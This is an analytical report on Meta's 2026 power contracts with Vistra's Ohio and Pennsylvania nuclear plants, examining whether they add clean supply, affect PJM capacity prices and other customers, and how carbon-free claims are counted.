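Vistra seems to have worked out how much more power its reactors could technically produce without a particular customer in mind. On the February call, Scotiabank analyst Andrew Weisel recalled the company talking about a potential of roughly 600 MW across its fleet, which is about the total of the Meta uprates and Comanche Peak. Vistra's September 2025 contract with Amazon also included an option to explore uprates at Comanche Peak. The idea of uprates was therefore not new in January 2026, but a company can know that a reactor could produce more without being close to ordering the turbines.

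Vistra acknowledged in its January 8-K that it calculated its return on the uprates by including some life-extension investments "that the Company expected to otherwise make" before applying for longer licenses. It therefore expected to spend this money even without Meta, though it didn't give an amount. This weakens the claim that Meta made all of the investment possible. But these investments are for keeping the reactors running rather than raising their power, so they are little evidence of whether Vistra would have added the 433 MW without Meta.

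#### Federal loans and other owners

Vistra might also have found the money elsewhere. The Department of Energy announced a conditional loan of up to $4.2 billion nine months after the contracts, without mentioning Meta. The loan came too late to explain the decision to sign the contracts, but it is relevant to what Vistra could have done without them.

Other owners are getting similar help. Patel (2026) reported in October, in *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*, that the department had conditionally offered Constellation up to $5 billion for 1.1 gigawatts of uprates at eight plants, or roughly $4,500 per kilowatt. A $26.5 billion package for two Southern Company utilities also helps finance nuclear uprates, according to POWER Magazine, but regulated utilities like these don't need a buyer like Meta.

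A low-interest federal loan would probably be worth less to Vistra than Meta's premium over the market price. If the uprates cost $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion, a loan for the full amount at two percentage points below the rate Vistra would otherwise pay would save it $26 million to $39 million a year, or about $7 to $11 for each MWh the uprates produce. Meta's estimated premium is $25 to $31 per MWh. The loan and the contract may also depend on each other, because a lender has more confidence in a borrower whose output is already sold.

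It would help to know how many owners are building uprates without a technology company as a customer. Constellation's Limerick plant in Pennsylvania may be one example. *P3 New Generation One Pager* (2026), a list of projects from the trade association PJM Power Providers Group, includes a 340 MW uprate there that Constellation announced in July 2025. It lists no customer for the uprate, but it also lists none for the restart at Three Mile Island, whose entire output Microsoft has agreed to buy, so Limerick could have a customer that isn't listed.

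#### How the termination rights affect the incentive

Meta's premium on existing output may matter as much to the uprates as the price of the new power. Before the first uprate starts in late 2031, Meta will probably have bought nearly 80 TWh from Perry and Davis-Besse. A premium of $25 to $31 per MWh on that output would total $2 billion to $2.5 billion, more than the $1.3 billion minimum cost of all four uprates.

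Whether this money leads to more power depends on terms the companies haven't disclosed. If Meta can cancel the whole purchase should Vistra not build the uprates, Vistra has a strong reason to build them, because it would otherwise risk losing its premium on 2,176 MW of existing output. If Meta can cancel only the uprates, Vistra keeps that premium either way. It would then build the uprates only if the new power paid for itself, and it could spend the premium on buying back shares.

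#### If another company had signed

Without Meta, Vistra might have signed a similar deal with another company. Doré told analysts that large technology companies were showing "a very high level of interest" in Beaver Valley, and Amazon had already signed at Comanche Peak. If another company would have paid for the same uprates, Meta's decision added little, although the new power would still exist because of contracts of this kind. Meta's own contribution is the difference between its deal and Vistra's next best offer. Whether technology companies in general are adding nuclear power depends on what would have happened if none of them were buying.

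Vistra's claim about the uprates is plausible. Meta's contracts provide a higher price and a guaranteed buyer for a project that would otherwise depend on power prices in the 2030s and beyond. But federal loans, other interested buyers and rising prices make it more likely that Vistra would have built some of the 433 MW without Meta, perhaps later.

### Were the license renewals already planned?

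The claim that the contracts add clean power is weaker for the license renewals. Vistra said in January that the contracts gave it the certainty to pursue them, but in November 2024 it had already notified the NRC about renewals for two plants. That was 14 months before the deal and a few weeks before Meta publicly asked nuclear developers for proposals.

The two unnamed plants were most likely Beaver Valley and Davis-Besse, whose licenses begin to expire in 2036 and 2037, because Perry was still waiting for its first renewal at the time. If so, Vistra was already planning the renewal that matters most to Meta before it signed the contracts. The 8-K also suggests this, because Vistra expected to spend money on life-extension work ahead of "future license extensions."

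Vistra could still have closed Davis-Besse if prices had fallen or inspections had gone badly, and ten more years of guaranteed sales give it a reason to keep the plant open. The contracts therefore probably raise the chance that the plant runs past 2037, but the evidence doesn't support attributing all of its output after that to Meta.

### The Treasury's test for new supply

The federal government drew this distinction in a rule for the hydrogen tax credit, which is worth up to $3 per kilogram to producers whose process causes few enough emissions. One way to make hydrogen is to split water with electricity. If a producer contracts with a reactor that was already serving the grid, other plants have to burn more fuel to supply everyone else. The Treasury Department and IRS therefore required producers who claim power from a particular plant to show, among other things, that the supply is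 "incremental." The rule doesn't apply to data centers, but its conditions fit the three parts of the Meta sale well.

#### Uprates count

The Treasury treats an uprate as new supply because it represents new production capacity. It spreads the gain over everything the plant generates: the added capacity, divided by the plant's capacity after the uprate, gives the share of each hour's output that counts. At Perry that would be

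213 ÷ 1,481 = 14.4 percent.

The uprate can't come more than 36 months before the hydrogen plant enters service. If the same rule applied to Meta, a data center that opened in 2036 couldn't claim Perry's 2031 uprate as new supply.

#### Existing reactors count in part

An existing reactor qualifies only if it meets several conditions meant to identify plants that were at risk of closing:

- It must be a merchant reactor or the only one at its site. Perry and Davis-Besse are both.
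- Its average receipts must have been below $43.75 per MWh in at least two of the years from 2017 to 2021. Neither reactor's receipts are public, but both probably pass, given that their owner went bankrupt during those years and the market monitor found them unprofitable.
- Without a direct connection to the reactor, the buyer needs a binding contract of at least 10 years that reduces the owner's exposure to changing prices. Meta's contracts last 20 years, and a power purchase agreement satisfies the requirement on prices. The buyer must also acquire and retire the attribute certificates, and Vistra hasn't disclosed whether Meta gets them.

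Even then, only 200 MWh per hour from each reactor counts. The Energy Department had advised that buying more than that would not meaningfully reduce the risk of closure, and the Treasury concluded that larger purchases would mostly take power from other uses.

This limit is stricter than it looks, because a 200 MW contract could save Perry only from a small loss. At a premium of $25 per MWh, the contract would bring in about $40 million a year, or less than $4 per MWh of the plant's total output. Meta is paying the premium on all of that output, which could cover a much larger loss. However, the financial test favors Vistra because it relies on receipts from 2017 to 2021. A reactor that was in financial trouble then can pass even if it is earning a healthy profit now.

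#### Renewals don't count

Some companies asked the Treasury to count the full output of any reactor that gets its license renewed, arguing that renewal is a major and often expensive business decision. The Treasury refused. Owners have consistently renewed licenses when they came due, and a reactor in good financial health is at least as likely to get a renewal as one in trouble. Many reactors that closed had already applied for a renewal or received one. Age determines when an owner applies, so a renewal is poor evidence that the plant would otherwise have closed.

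That argument applies directly to Davis-Besse. Under the Treasury's approach, its output after 2037 wouldn't become additional just because Vistra had renewed the license.

#### The result

The Office of Nuclear Energy's *The Hydrogen Production Tax Credit Explained for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes two other ways to qualify, but neither helps Vistra's plants. One is for reactors that restart after at least a year's shutdown, like the one at Three Mile Island. The other is for plants in states with strict emissions limits, and the examples given are in California and Washington.

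| Part of the sale | Sold to Meta | Counts as new supply |
|---|---|---|
| Perry, existing output | 1,268 MW | 200 MW |
| Davis-Besse, existing output | 908 MW | 200 MW |
| Uprates at all three plants | 433 MW | 433 MW |
| Total | 2,609 MW | 833 MW (32%) |

The table's figures depend on Meta receiving the certificates and on a reactor being able to qualify both for its uprate and as a plant at risk. Over 20 years, 833 MW would produce about 134 TWh. If Perry and Davis-Besse did not meet the conditions for existing reactors, only the uprates would qualify, and they make up 17 percent of the sale.

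### What models of closures and purchases found

The effect on emissions depends on what would replace the power. For its rule on the hydrogen tax credit, the Treasury collected several studies of new electrolyzers that run on clean power from existing plants. The credit allows at most 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each kilogram of hydrogen. Wilson Ricks and colleagues modeled California in 2030, with a grid that was already 82 percent carbon-free, and found emissions of nearly 20 kilograms. Dan Esposito and colleagues found 22 to 40 kilograms across 14 regions that cover the mainland United States.

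An electrolyzer needs roughly 55 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of hydrogen, so these results amount to about 0.36 to 0.73 metric tons of carbon dioxide per MWh. The low end is about what an efficient gas plant emits. Even on a fairly clean grid, the plants that increase their output to meet new demand usually burn fuel.

At the same rates, closing Perry and Davis-Besse would add between 6 million and 13 million tons a year, while the 433 MW of uprates would avoid between 1.3 million and 2.5 million. Keeping the plants open would therefore do much more for the climate than the uprates, if the plants would otherwise have closed. New gas plants would probably be the main replacement. The PJM Power Providers Group lists 7,200 MW of planned gas plants at two sites in western Pennsylvania, one of them a former coal plant at Shippingport, where Beaver Valley is located.

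The hydrogen studies apply only partly to Meta. They measure the effect of demand created by a subsidy, whereas Vistra's contracts aren't tied to any data center. If Meta would have built the same data centers without the contracts, the data centers cause the extra emissions, and buying Perry's existing output does not change those emissions.

In 2019, while Ohio was debating its nuclear subsidy, PJM modeled plant closures at the request of Pennsylvania's utility commission and Ohio's consumer advocate. i360Gov's *As Ohio Senate nears vote on nuke subsidy bill* reports in its headline that closing the plants could save $1.6 billion. Closing low-cost reactors alone would raise prices, because more expensive plants would have to run instead. A saving makes sense only if new plants replace the reactors, most likely efficient gas plants that investors wouldn't build while the reactors stayed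 open. The grid now has so little spare capacity that PJM could hardly count on replacements arriving in time, so the 2019 figure is a poor guide to what a closure would cost today.

### How much of the 421 TWh is additional

The total depends on which counterfactual one accepts.

| Without Meta's contracts | Additional output | Share of 421 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra builds the uprates and renews the licenses anyway | 0 TWh | 0% |
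| Vistra doesn't build the uprates, but both Ohio plants keep running | 70 TWh | 17% |
| Vistra doesn't build the uprates, and Davis-Besse closes in April 2037 | 148 TWh | 35% |
| Vistra doesn't build the uprates, and both Ohio plants close at the end of 2032 | 323 TWh | 77% |
| Vistra doesn't build the uprates, and both Ohio plants close before Meta's purchases begin | 421 TWh | 100% |

The 17 percent case has the best support. Vistra had good reasons to keep both Ohio plants open, while the uprates need a large investment that Meta's price makes more attractive. But 70 TWh is probably a little high as an estimate of Meta's own effect, since Vistra might have built some of the uprates for another buyer. The 35 percent case is possible, particularly if Davis-Besse needs expensive repairs, but it shouldn't be the default because it requires that, without Meta, Vistra would have given up on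 a renewal it was probably already planning.

These totals cover only the power Meta buys. With renewed licenses, the uprated reactors could keep producing the extra power after the contracts end, which would raise the uprates' total. If the uprates don't each get their own 20-year term, Meta would buy less of the extra power, but the reactors could still produce it.

When the contracts would add clean power is less uncertain than how much they would add. If Perry and Davis-Besse would have kept running without the contracts, the deals add nothing before late 2031, no matter how many megawatt-hours Meta has paid for by then. They could reduce output slightly before then, because installing new equipment may lengthen refueling outages. An extra 30 days offline at Perry would reduce output by about 913,000 MWh, more than its uprate would add in six months.

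## Whether the contracts take power from other grid users

Demand on the PJM grid is growing now, but the first extra power from Vistra's uprates isn't due until late 2031. Critics suspect that until then Meta will be using electricity other customers need. A contract can divert power from them in three senses:

- Physical diversion: the plant's electricity stops reaching the public grid.
- Balance diversion: the same supply has to serve more demand, which leaves less for everyone else.
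- Contractual diversion: other buyers lose the chance to buy the plant's output at a stable price for many years.

(A contract can also affect who may claim to use clean power, but that depends on certificates rather than on the supply of electricity.)

### The electricity still reaches the grid

Vistra said in January that the plants' electricity "will continue to go to the grid for all electricity users." That is accurate, so the contracts don't physically divert power from other users. But the grid may still have too little electricity, which Vistra's statement doesn't address.

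Amazon's original plan to take up to 960 MW directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant raised a real concern about physically diverting power from the grid. In November 2024 FERC rejected an agreement that would have raised the direct supply from 300 MW to 480 MW. Two utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power, had argued that the data centers would still rely on the grid without paying their share of its costs. They estimated the cost to other customers could reach $140 million a year, which Talen, the plant's main owner, disputed.

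FERC took up the general question in February 2025. In December it found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable because they didn't treat co-located users consistently and transparently, according to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. FERC told PJM to offer several kinds of grid service. For example, a co-located data center could reserve a fixed amount of power from the grid, or take power only when the lines have room.

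When FERC ordered further changes to PJM's tariff in June 2026, Commissioner Judy Chang warned that co-located users who take little or no grid service could shift costs to other customers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

Co-location doesn't necessarily leave other customers with less power. If Amazon's data centers would otherwise have drawn 960 MW from the grid, moving them beside the reactors removes 960 MW of both supply and demand. The main difference is who pays for power lines and backup. By the same reasoning, Amazon's later switch to a front-of-the-meter contract kept the reactors' output on the grid but didn't leave more of it for other customers. The same reasoning applies to Meta's contracts.

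### A new 1,000 MW data center

Suppose a new data center in PJM uses 1,000 MW when demand on the grid peaks. PJM also needs reserves, because power plants break down and demand can exceed the forecast. For the year starting in June 2028, it aims for installed capacity 20 percent higher than peak demand, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The data center therefore requires 1,200 MW of installed capacity.

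PJM's auctions use a stricter measure. They credit a plant only with what PJM expects it to contribute when the grid is under most strain, which averages about 78 percent of installed capacity. To get the requirement in credited capacity, PJM multiplies peak demand by 0.9401:

1,000 × 0.9401 = about 940 MW.

This is the same requirement in different units, since 78 percent of 1,200 MW is about 940 MW.

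PJM would need another 940 MW whether the data center's owner signed a contract with Perry, with another existing plant or with nobody. Perry was already part of PJM's supply. If Meta bought Perry's output without building any data centers, the balance between supply and demand wouldn't change.

The uprates do add supply. The table shows how much of the 940 MW they could cover, assuming the data center opens in 2027, PJM credits the uprates in full, and Beaver Valley's two reactors split their 140 MW equally.

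| Period | Needed for the data center | Uprates running | Still needed from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to late 2031 | 940 MW | 0 MW | 940 MW |
| After Perry's uprate, late 2031 | 940 MW | 213 MW | 727 MW |
| After Beaver Valley 2's, 2032 | 940 MW | 283 MW | 657 MW |
| After Beaver Valley 1's, 2033 | 940 MW | 353 MW | 587 MW |
| After Davis-Besse's, late 2034 | 940 MW | 433 MW | 507 MW |

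For more than four years, the contracts add no new generation to replace the power the data center uses. Even after 2034, the uprates, which increase the plants' output, cover less than half of what this one data center requires. If Vistra would have built some of the uprates without Meta, the contracts offset even less of that demand.

### What supplies Meta's Ohio data centers

Meta's largest site in Ohio is Prometheus, in New Albany, which the company has described as a one-gigawatt computing cluster. The 1,000 MW example is therefore fairly realistic, except that Prometheus won't get all its power from the grid.

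Williams, a pipeline company, is building two gas-fired plants in New Albany, with a combined capacity of 400 MW, to supply Meta directly. When Williams announced the project, called Socrates, in 2025, it expected to finish in the second half of 2026. If Prometheus uses 1,000 MW and the gas plants supply 400 MW, the site still needs 600 MW from the grid, or about 564 MW of credited capacity. It would need more whenever one of the gas plants broke down, unless Meta had its own backup or reduced its computing.

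The rest of the electricity comes through the lines of the local utility, AEP Ohio, from whichever plants are running on the PJM grid. These include Perry and Davis-Besse, but also many gas and coal plants. Gas made up 46 percent of the capacity PJM secured for 2028–29, nuclear 20 percent and coal 18 percent, according to PJM (2026). When Prometheus uses more power, the reactors can't produce more because they already run at full power, so other plants, which mostly burn gas or coal, have to.

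Prometheus is not nuclear-powered in any physical sense. The new plants built for Meta in New Albany burn gas. They protect other customers from part of Meta's demand, which the contracts for Perry and Davis-Besse don't do.

Ohio has also tried to protect other customers from the cost of power lines. In July 2025 the state's utility commission ordered new large data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents the state's households, had supported the plan. The order addresses the risk that AEP Ohio builds lines for a data center that is never built or turns out smaller than planned, but it doesn't add any power plants.

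### Capacity prices and the shortfall

The cost of too little supply is clearest in PJM's capacity auctions, where the price rose more than ninefold in a single auction and has since stayed at a temporary cap.

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Estimated price without the cap | Total | Reserve target | Reserve secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | No cap then | $2.2 billion | 17.7% | 20.4% |
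| 2025–26 | $269.92 | No cap then | $14.7 billion | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The prices apply to most of PJM, though a few areas have sometimes paid more. In the latest auction, in July 2026, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. It fell about 6,500 MW short in the auction before that. These were the first two auctions in which the grid as a whole fell short. PJM doesn't expect this to make blackouts certain, but it will have to run the system with thinner reserves and more risk.

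PJM and the governors of its 13 states agreed on the price cap and a minimum price, and FERC extended both in April 2026. The aim was to limit price swings while PJM reforms the market, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). PJM estimates that without the cap, the July auction would have cost customers another $13.3 billion and secured only 77 MW more. That estimate uses the offers sellers actually made, so it doesn't account for plants investors might have built in the hope of higher prices. PJM acknowledges that a cap can reduce investment.

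The cap also makes it hard to calculate what a single data center costs other customers. Adding 1,000 MW of demand to the July auction would have raised the shortfall from 6,831 MW to about 7,771 MW, but the price would have stayed at $325, as it would have if 1,000 MW had been removed. Prometheus alone therefore doesn't raise the capacity price, and neither does any other single data center of that size, but together they have raised it a great deal.

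### The market monitor's estimates

The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has tried to measure the combined effect. It compares what an auction actually cost with what it would have cost if PJM had left data centers out of its demand forecast. For 2027–28, that calculation is roughly

$16.4 billion − $9.9 billion = $6.5 billion.

Data centers thus accounted for 40 percent of the total, which means they raised the cost by about two thirds. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that they accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the cost in the July 2026 auction. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion.

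The price cap keeps these figures lower than they would otherwise be. Without the cap, the July auction would have cost $29.7 billion. Without data centers, it would have cost about $10.1 billion with or without the cap, because the price would have been below it. By the monitor's method, data centers would therefore have added nearly $20 billion to the cost of that auction alone if there had been no cap.

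Utility Dive reported in January that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost for 2027–28 was for data centers that didn't exist yet but that developers might finish by then. PJM has to buy capacity ahead of time, so it relies on forecasts that start with what utilities expect their customers to build.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members are large electricity users, blames speculative forecasts for a 61 percent increase in capacity prices and existing and committed data centers for a 4 percent increase (*Watchdog*, 2026). It also says unbuilt data centers could add more than $47 billion over three years, but this appears to be a mistake. According to Utility Dive, $47.2 billion was the total cost of capacity in the three auctions, and the monitor attributed $21.3 billion of it to forecast data centers.

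#### Objections to the method

The main weakness of the estimates is that they change demand but hold supply fixed. With lower prices, owners might have closed more old plants and built fewer new ones, so supply would have tightened anyway. The monitor acknowledges this in comments quoted by RTO Insider. It thinks PJM would eventually have run short even without data centers, but slowly enough for the market to react. The $29.4 billion is therefore best read as the cost of demand growing faster than supply could follow, and the comparison becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

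Data centers are only one reason supply is short. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* also cites plant retirements, delays in connecting new plants and supply-chain problems. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), New Jersey's regulators found that investors are also wary of building in PJM because they can't tell how many data centers will arrive or how PJM will change its market rules. Some of that hesitation is therefore an effect of the data center boom.

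Other people's bills rise by less than the full amount because data centers pay part of it themselves. PJM also notes that customers with long-term contracts or their own power plants aren't exposed to the auction price. The monitor's estimates cover all data centers in PJM and don't include a separate figure for Meta.

The demand forecasts may be the biggest problem. In November, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities had lowered their estimates of large new demand. Analysts at Jefferies thought this could reduce PJM's planned emergency purchase of capacity from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW. If the lower forecasts are right, most of the shortfall in the July auction came from data centers that won't be running in 2028–29. That would support the monitor's complaint that other customers are paying for speculative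 demand, but would also mean the physical shortage is much less severe than the auction suggested.

### Whether old reactors replace new plants

Defenders of the contracts can fairly answer most of this criticism by saying that the data centers cause the shortage and would have needed just as much electricity if Meta had never signed with Vistra. The 1,000 MW example shows that this answer is correct, though incomplete. Vistra hasn't tied the contracts to any particular data center, and nothing suggests that Prometheus would have been canceled without them.

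The reply fails if Meta would otherwise have paid for new power plants. Suppose that without the Ohio reactors, Meta would have financed a 600 MW gas plant ready in 2030. Signing with Vistra instead would leave the grid with 600 MW less capacity from 2030 until late 2031, and still 167 MW less once all the uprates were running. The data center's demand is the same in both cases, so the contracts would cause this loss.

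Meta's other purchases are evidence that it isn't buying power from existing reactors in place of new supply. Its agreements with Oklo and TerraPower cover up to 3,990 MW of new nuclear capacity, and Williams is building new gas plants for it. Meta would have had less reason to make these deals if it saw existing reactors as a substitute for new supply. The Ohio reactors also can't have replaced new reactors before 2030, because Meta had no new reactors to buy from that soon.

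Meta has only secured rights to part of the Oklo and TerraPower capacity. If those projects become expensive, Meta can drop them more easily because it has 2,176 MW of existing nuclear output under contract into the 2040s. The Vistra contracts may also have reduced Meta's interest in supply that can be built sooner than a reactor, such as gas plants or solar farms with batteries.

The amount of money involved makes this possibility worth taking seriously. On the earlier estimates, Meta is paying at least $433 million a year more than the market price for the existing output. PJM is willing to pay an average of up to $555 per MW per day for new capacity in its planned emergency purchase, which is about $203,000 per MW a year. At that price, $433 million would pay for

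$433 million ÷ $203,000 = about 2,130 MW

of new credited capacity. Meta wouldn't get any electricity for those payments, only the assurance that the plants were there, and developers might not be able to build so much in time. But the premium is clearly large enough to support a lot of new supply if Meta had chosen to spend it that way.

The evidence doesn't show that Meta gave up any particular new plant in favor of the Ohio reactors. The contracts could plausibly replace some purchases from new plants in the 2030s, when such plants would be available and Meta will still be buying the reactors' existing output.

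### What other buyers lose

For 20 years, the only thing the contracts themselves clearly take from other grid users is the chance to sign a long-term contract for the output of Perry and Davis-Besse. The two plants' 2,176 MW is about 7 percent of the nuclear capacity PJM secured in the July auction, and about 1.5 percent of all its capacity.

A stable price has become much more valuable since the capacity price jumped. A group of customers that needs 940 MW of credited capacity would have paid about $10 million for it at the 2024–25 price. At the 2028–29 price, it pays

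940 × $325 × 365 = about $112 million a year.

A buyer whose long-term contract includes capacity at a fixed price avoids the increase in capacity prices. Meta may therefore have protected itself from high prices that its data centers are helping to cause, while customers without such contracts pay the full amount.

The contracts don't raise the price in PJM's capacity auction, because they don't change supply or demand there. Owners of existing plants generally have to offer their capacity to PJM whether or not they have already sold it, and PJM counts Meta's demand either way.

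How much other buyers have lost depends on what they could realistically have bought. Without Meta, Vistra would probably have sold the output in the market, under shorter contracts or through its own retail business. Few households or small companies could sign a 20-year contract with a nuclear plant, and there is no sign that Vistra offered them one. Large manufacturers, city-owned utilities and other technology companies are more likely to have lost out. A manufacturer hoping to pay $55 per MWh for 20 years can't compete with a buyer paying around $80.

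Other long-term supply remains for sale, including Beaver Valley's 1,872 MW, but technology companies are interested in that too. If they contract for the output of most existing reactors in PJM, other customers will depend more on short-term prices, even though every reactor still feeds the grid. The two Ohio plants supply a small part of that output, and the effect would come from many such contracts together.

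### Proposals to make large users bring new supply

In 2026 the federal government, state governors, PJM and its market monitor all proposed that large new users provide or pay for new supply. They disagree about what counts as new, and that definition determines whether Meta could use its Vistra contracts to meet the requirement.

#### The pledge Meta signed

On 4 March 2026, Meta signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The companies agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers and to pay the full cost of the infrastructure that delivers it. The accompanying *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) goes further and describes this as a guarantee that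 data centers won't raise households' electricity costs.

The American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by cities and other public bodies, quotes the key condition as allowing companies to buy from "new or otherwise additive power plants." The uprates should qualify. The existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse isn't new, so it could qualify only if "additive" includes plants that would have closed without the buyer. The evidence that these two would have closed is weak.

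Meta signed the Vistra contracts two months before the pledge, so it didn't sign them to fulfill the pledge. It could still meet the pledge with other supply, such as the gas plants in New Albany and the planned reactors. But it could count the 2,609 MW from Vistra toward the pledge only by reading its wording loosely.

Bowring argues that the companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's present rules, however many contracts they sign. As long as PJM buys capacity for data centers and everyone else in the same auction, new data centers raise the price for all customers. Bowring told Utility Dive that PJM was acting as if it were "business as usual."

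#### PJM's backstop purchase

In January 2026 the governors and the White House called on PJM to hold a special auction offering 15-year contracts to new power plants. PJM plans to buy enough new capacity to fill the shortfall left by the July auction, through what it calls the Reliability Backstop Procurement. The payments would end no later than 2043, so a plant that opens late would receive them for fewer years.

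PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), in the version its board approved in July, requires a project to add capacity that PJM hasn't secured in an earlier auction and to be running by 1 June 2032. The existing reactors don't meet these conditions. Perry's uprate, due in late 2031, could meet the deadline, but the other three uprates would probably be too late.

FERC largely accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months over three issues, including how to divide the costs. PJM filed an amended version on 29 October and now hopes to open bidding on 1 March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). The amended plan would charge each area according to the growth in demand from its large users.

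Under the July version, if a utility didn't assign the cost charged to an area to particular customers, such as data centers, PJM would spread it over everyone in the area, including households. Whether Ohio households are protected will therefore depend partly on decisions in Ohio. Staff at New Jersey's utility regulator had asked PJM in February to make sure that data centers pay, preferably directly, according to PJM's *Stakeholder feedback on reliability backstop procurement* (2026).

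#### The market monitor's stricter version

PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, wants PJM to take new data centers out of the ordinary auctions. Under its *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), every new data center of 5 MW or more would need a 15-year contract with a new power plant in the same part of the grid. The plant's output would have to match the data center's consumption hour by hour. Data centers without a contract would go into a separate auction, and those that still had no new supply could have their power cut when the grid ran short.

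The monitor objects to PJM's plan because the plan covers only the shortfall. Suppose the grid has 500 MW more credited capacity than it needs, and a 1,000 MW data center arrives that requires 940 MW of it. PJM would buy only the 440 MW shortfall. The data center would use up the other 500 MW, which had been keeping prices down for existing customers. Under the monitor's proposal, the data center would have to bring the full 940 MW.

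None of Meta's 2,609 MW from Vistra would count as new capacity, because the monitor excludes existing plants, license renewals and uprates to stop owners from relabeling old capacity as new. Excluding renewals is reasonable, since owners usually seek them anyway. But excluding Perry's uprate seems too strict, because it would add 213 MW to the grid.

#### Cutting power to new users first

In August 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve a different kind of protection. When supply runs dangerously low, utilities would have to cut power to large new users before households and other existing customers, unless the new users had brought new capacity. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM also proposed to leave large new users that hadn't brought new capacity out of its calculation of how much capacity to buy, starting with the auction for 2029–30. Other customers would then no longer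 pay the higher prices caused by buying capacity for those users.

PJM would keep a register of large users and share the information with states, utilities and regulators, subject to confidentiality requirements. States would decide which customers in their area lose power first, and could use the register to identify which customers the cuts would apply to. PJM warned that households could bear a disproportionate share of the costs and blackouts if states did nothing. An earlier version of the plan would have made the register public, and PJM (2026) suggested that this register would also help states and utilities check whether companies were keeping the White House pledge.

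| Proposal or pledge | Existing output (2,176 MW) | Uprates (433 MW) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Only if saving a plant from closure counts | Count | Voluntary; Meta signed in March 2026 |
| PJM's backstop purchase | Doesn't count | Perry's 213 MW could meet the deadline | PJM plans to open bidding in March 2027 |
| Cutting new users first | Doesn't count | Should count once running | PJM filed it in August 2026 |
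| Market monitor's proposal | Doesn't count | Don't count | PJM filed a different plan |

PJM's proposal to cut power to new users first would matter most to Meta. A new Meta data center that relied only on Perry's existing output would be among the first to lose power in an emergency, even if Perry were running normally and Meta were paying for all its output. To avoid that, Meta would need new capacity at least equal to the data center's peak demand. The Vistra contracts could provide at most 433 MW of new capacity, and none before late 2031.

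## Who may call the power carbon-free

A company that holds a plant's attribute certificates can call the matching electricity carbon-free, even if its contract adds no carbon-free electricity. Whether the contract adds any depends on what the plant would have produced without it. If Perry would have kept running anyway, Meta could hold every certificate from the plant and report zero emissions for the matching electricity, but the contract would not have reduced emissions.

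### Two ways to count the same electricity

Most large companies calculate their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The Protocol puts emissions from purchased electricity in a category called scope 2. Since 2015, its guidance has required companies with electricity contracts or certificates to calculate scope 2 in two ways, according to the Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026).

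Under the location-based method, a company counts the average emissions of the grid where it uses power, whatever contracts it has signed. Under the market-based method, it counts the emissions of the plants whose power or certificates it has bought.

Take a data center in PJM that uses 1 TWh a year, a steady draw of about 114 MW. The US average can stand in for PJM's mix. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, put it at 369 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, or 0.369 metric tons per MWh. The location-based figure is then

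1,000,000 MWh × 0.369 = 369,000 tons.

Now suppose the data center's owner buys a million nuclear certificates, about a tenth of what Perry produces in a year, and retires them so nobody else can use them. Its market-based figure drops to zero, but its location-based figure is still 369,000 tons because the data center draws the same power from the same grid.

The 369,000 tons could be far off for a real site. Guidi and colleagues estimated that the electricity used by the largest American data centers was 52 percent more carbon-intensive than the national average. At that intensity the figure would be 561,000 tons, while the zero would stay the same on any grid.

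### What happens to everyone else's figures

When one customer claims the reactors' output, the electricity left for everyone else has a higher share of coal and gas. The Protocol calls this remainder the residual mix, and companies without certificates are supposed to use it in their market-based figures.

Imagine a small grid with ten customers, each using 1 TWh a year. The grid emits 3.69 million tons, and at first nobody holds certificates. Then the data center retires a million of them. The other nine customers now share all the emissions:

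3,690,000 tons ÷ 9,000,000 MWh = 0.41 tons per MWh.

| Market-based emissions (tons) | Before | After, others use the residual mix | After, others use the grid average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 369,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other nine | 369,000 | 410,000 | 369,000 |
| Total reported | 3,690,000 | 3,690,000 | 3,321,000 |
| Total the grid emits | 3,690,000 | 3,690,000 | 3,690,000 |

In the middle column, the other nine report 11 percent more emissions, although they have changed nothing. The accounting in the last column is worse, because the reports omit 369,000 tons that the power plants still emit. The present rules allow this because a company that has no residual mix figure may use the grid average, which counts the reactors' output a second time.

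PJM is far larger than this imaginary grid, so the Vistra contracts would have a smaller effect on each customer. Perry and Davis-Besse produce about 17.5 TWh a year. If PJM generates roughly 800 TWh a year at the US average emissions rate and nobody else has claimed any of it, removing the two plants raises the residual mix from 369 to about 377 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 2 percent. Meta could report about 6.5 million tons less than it would without certificates. The same amount would be added to other customers' combined emissions, but much of it would go unreported because households don't file emissions reports.

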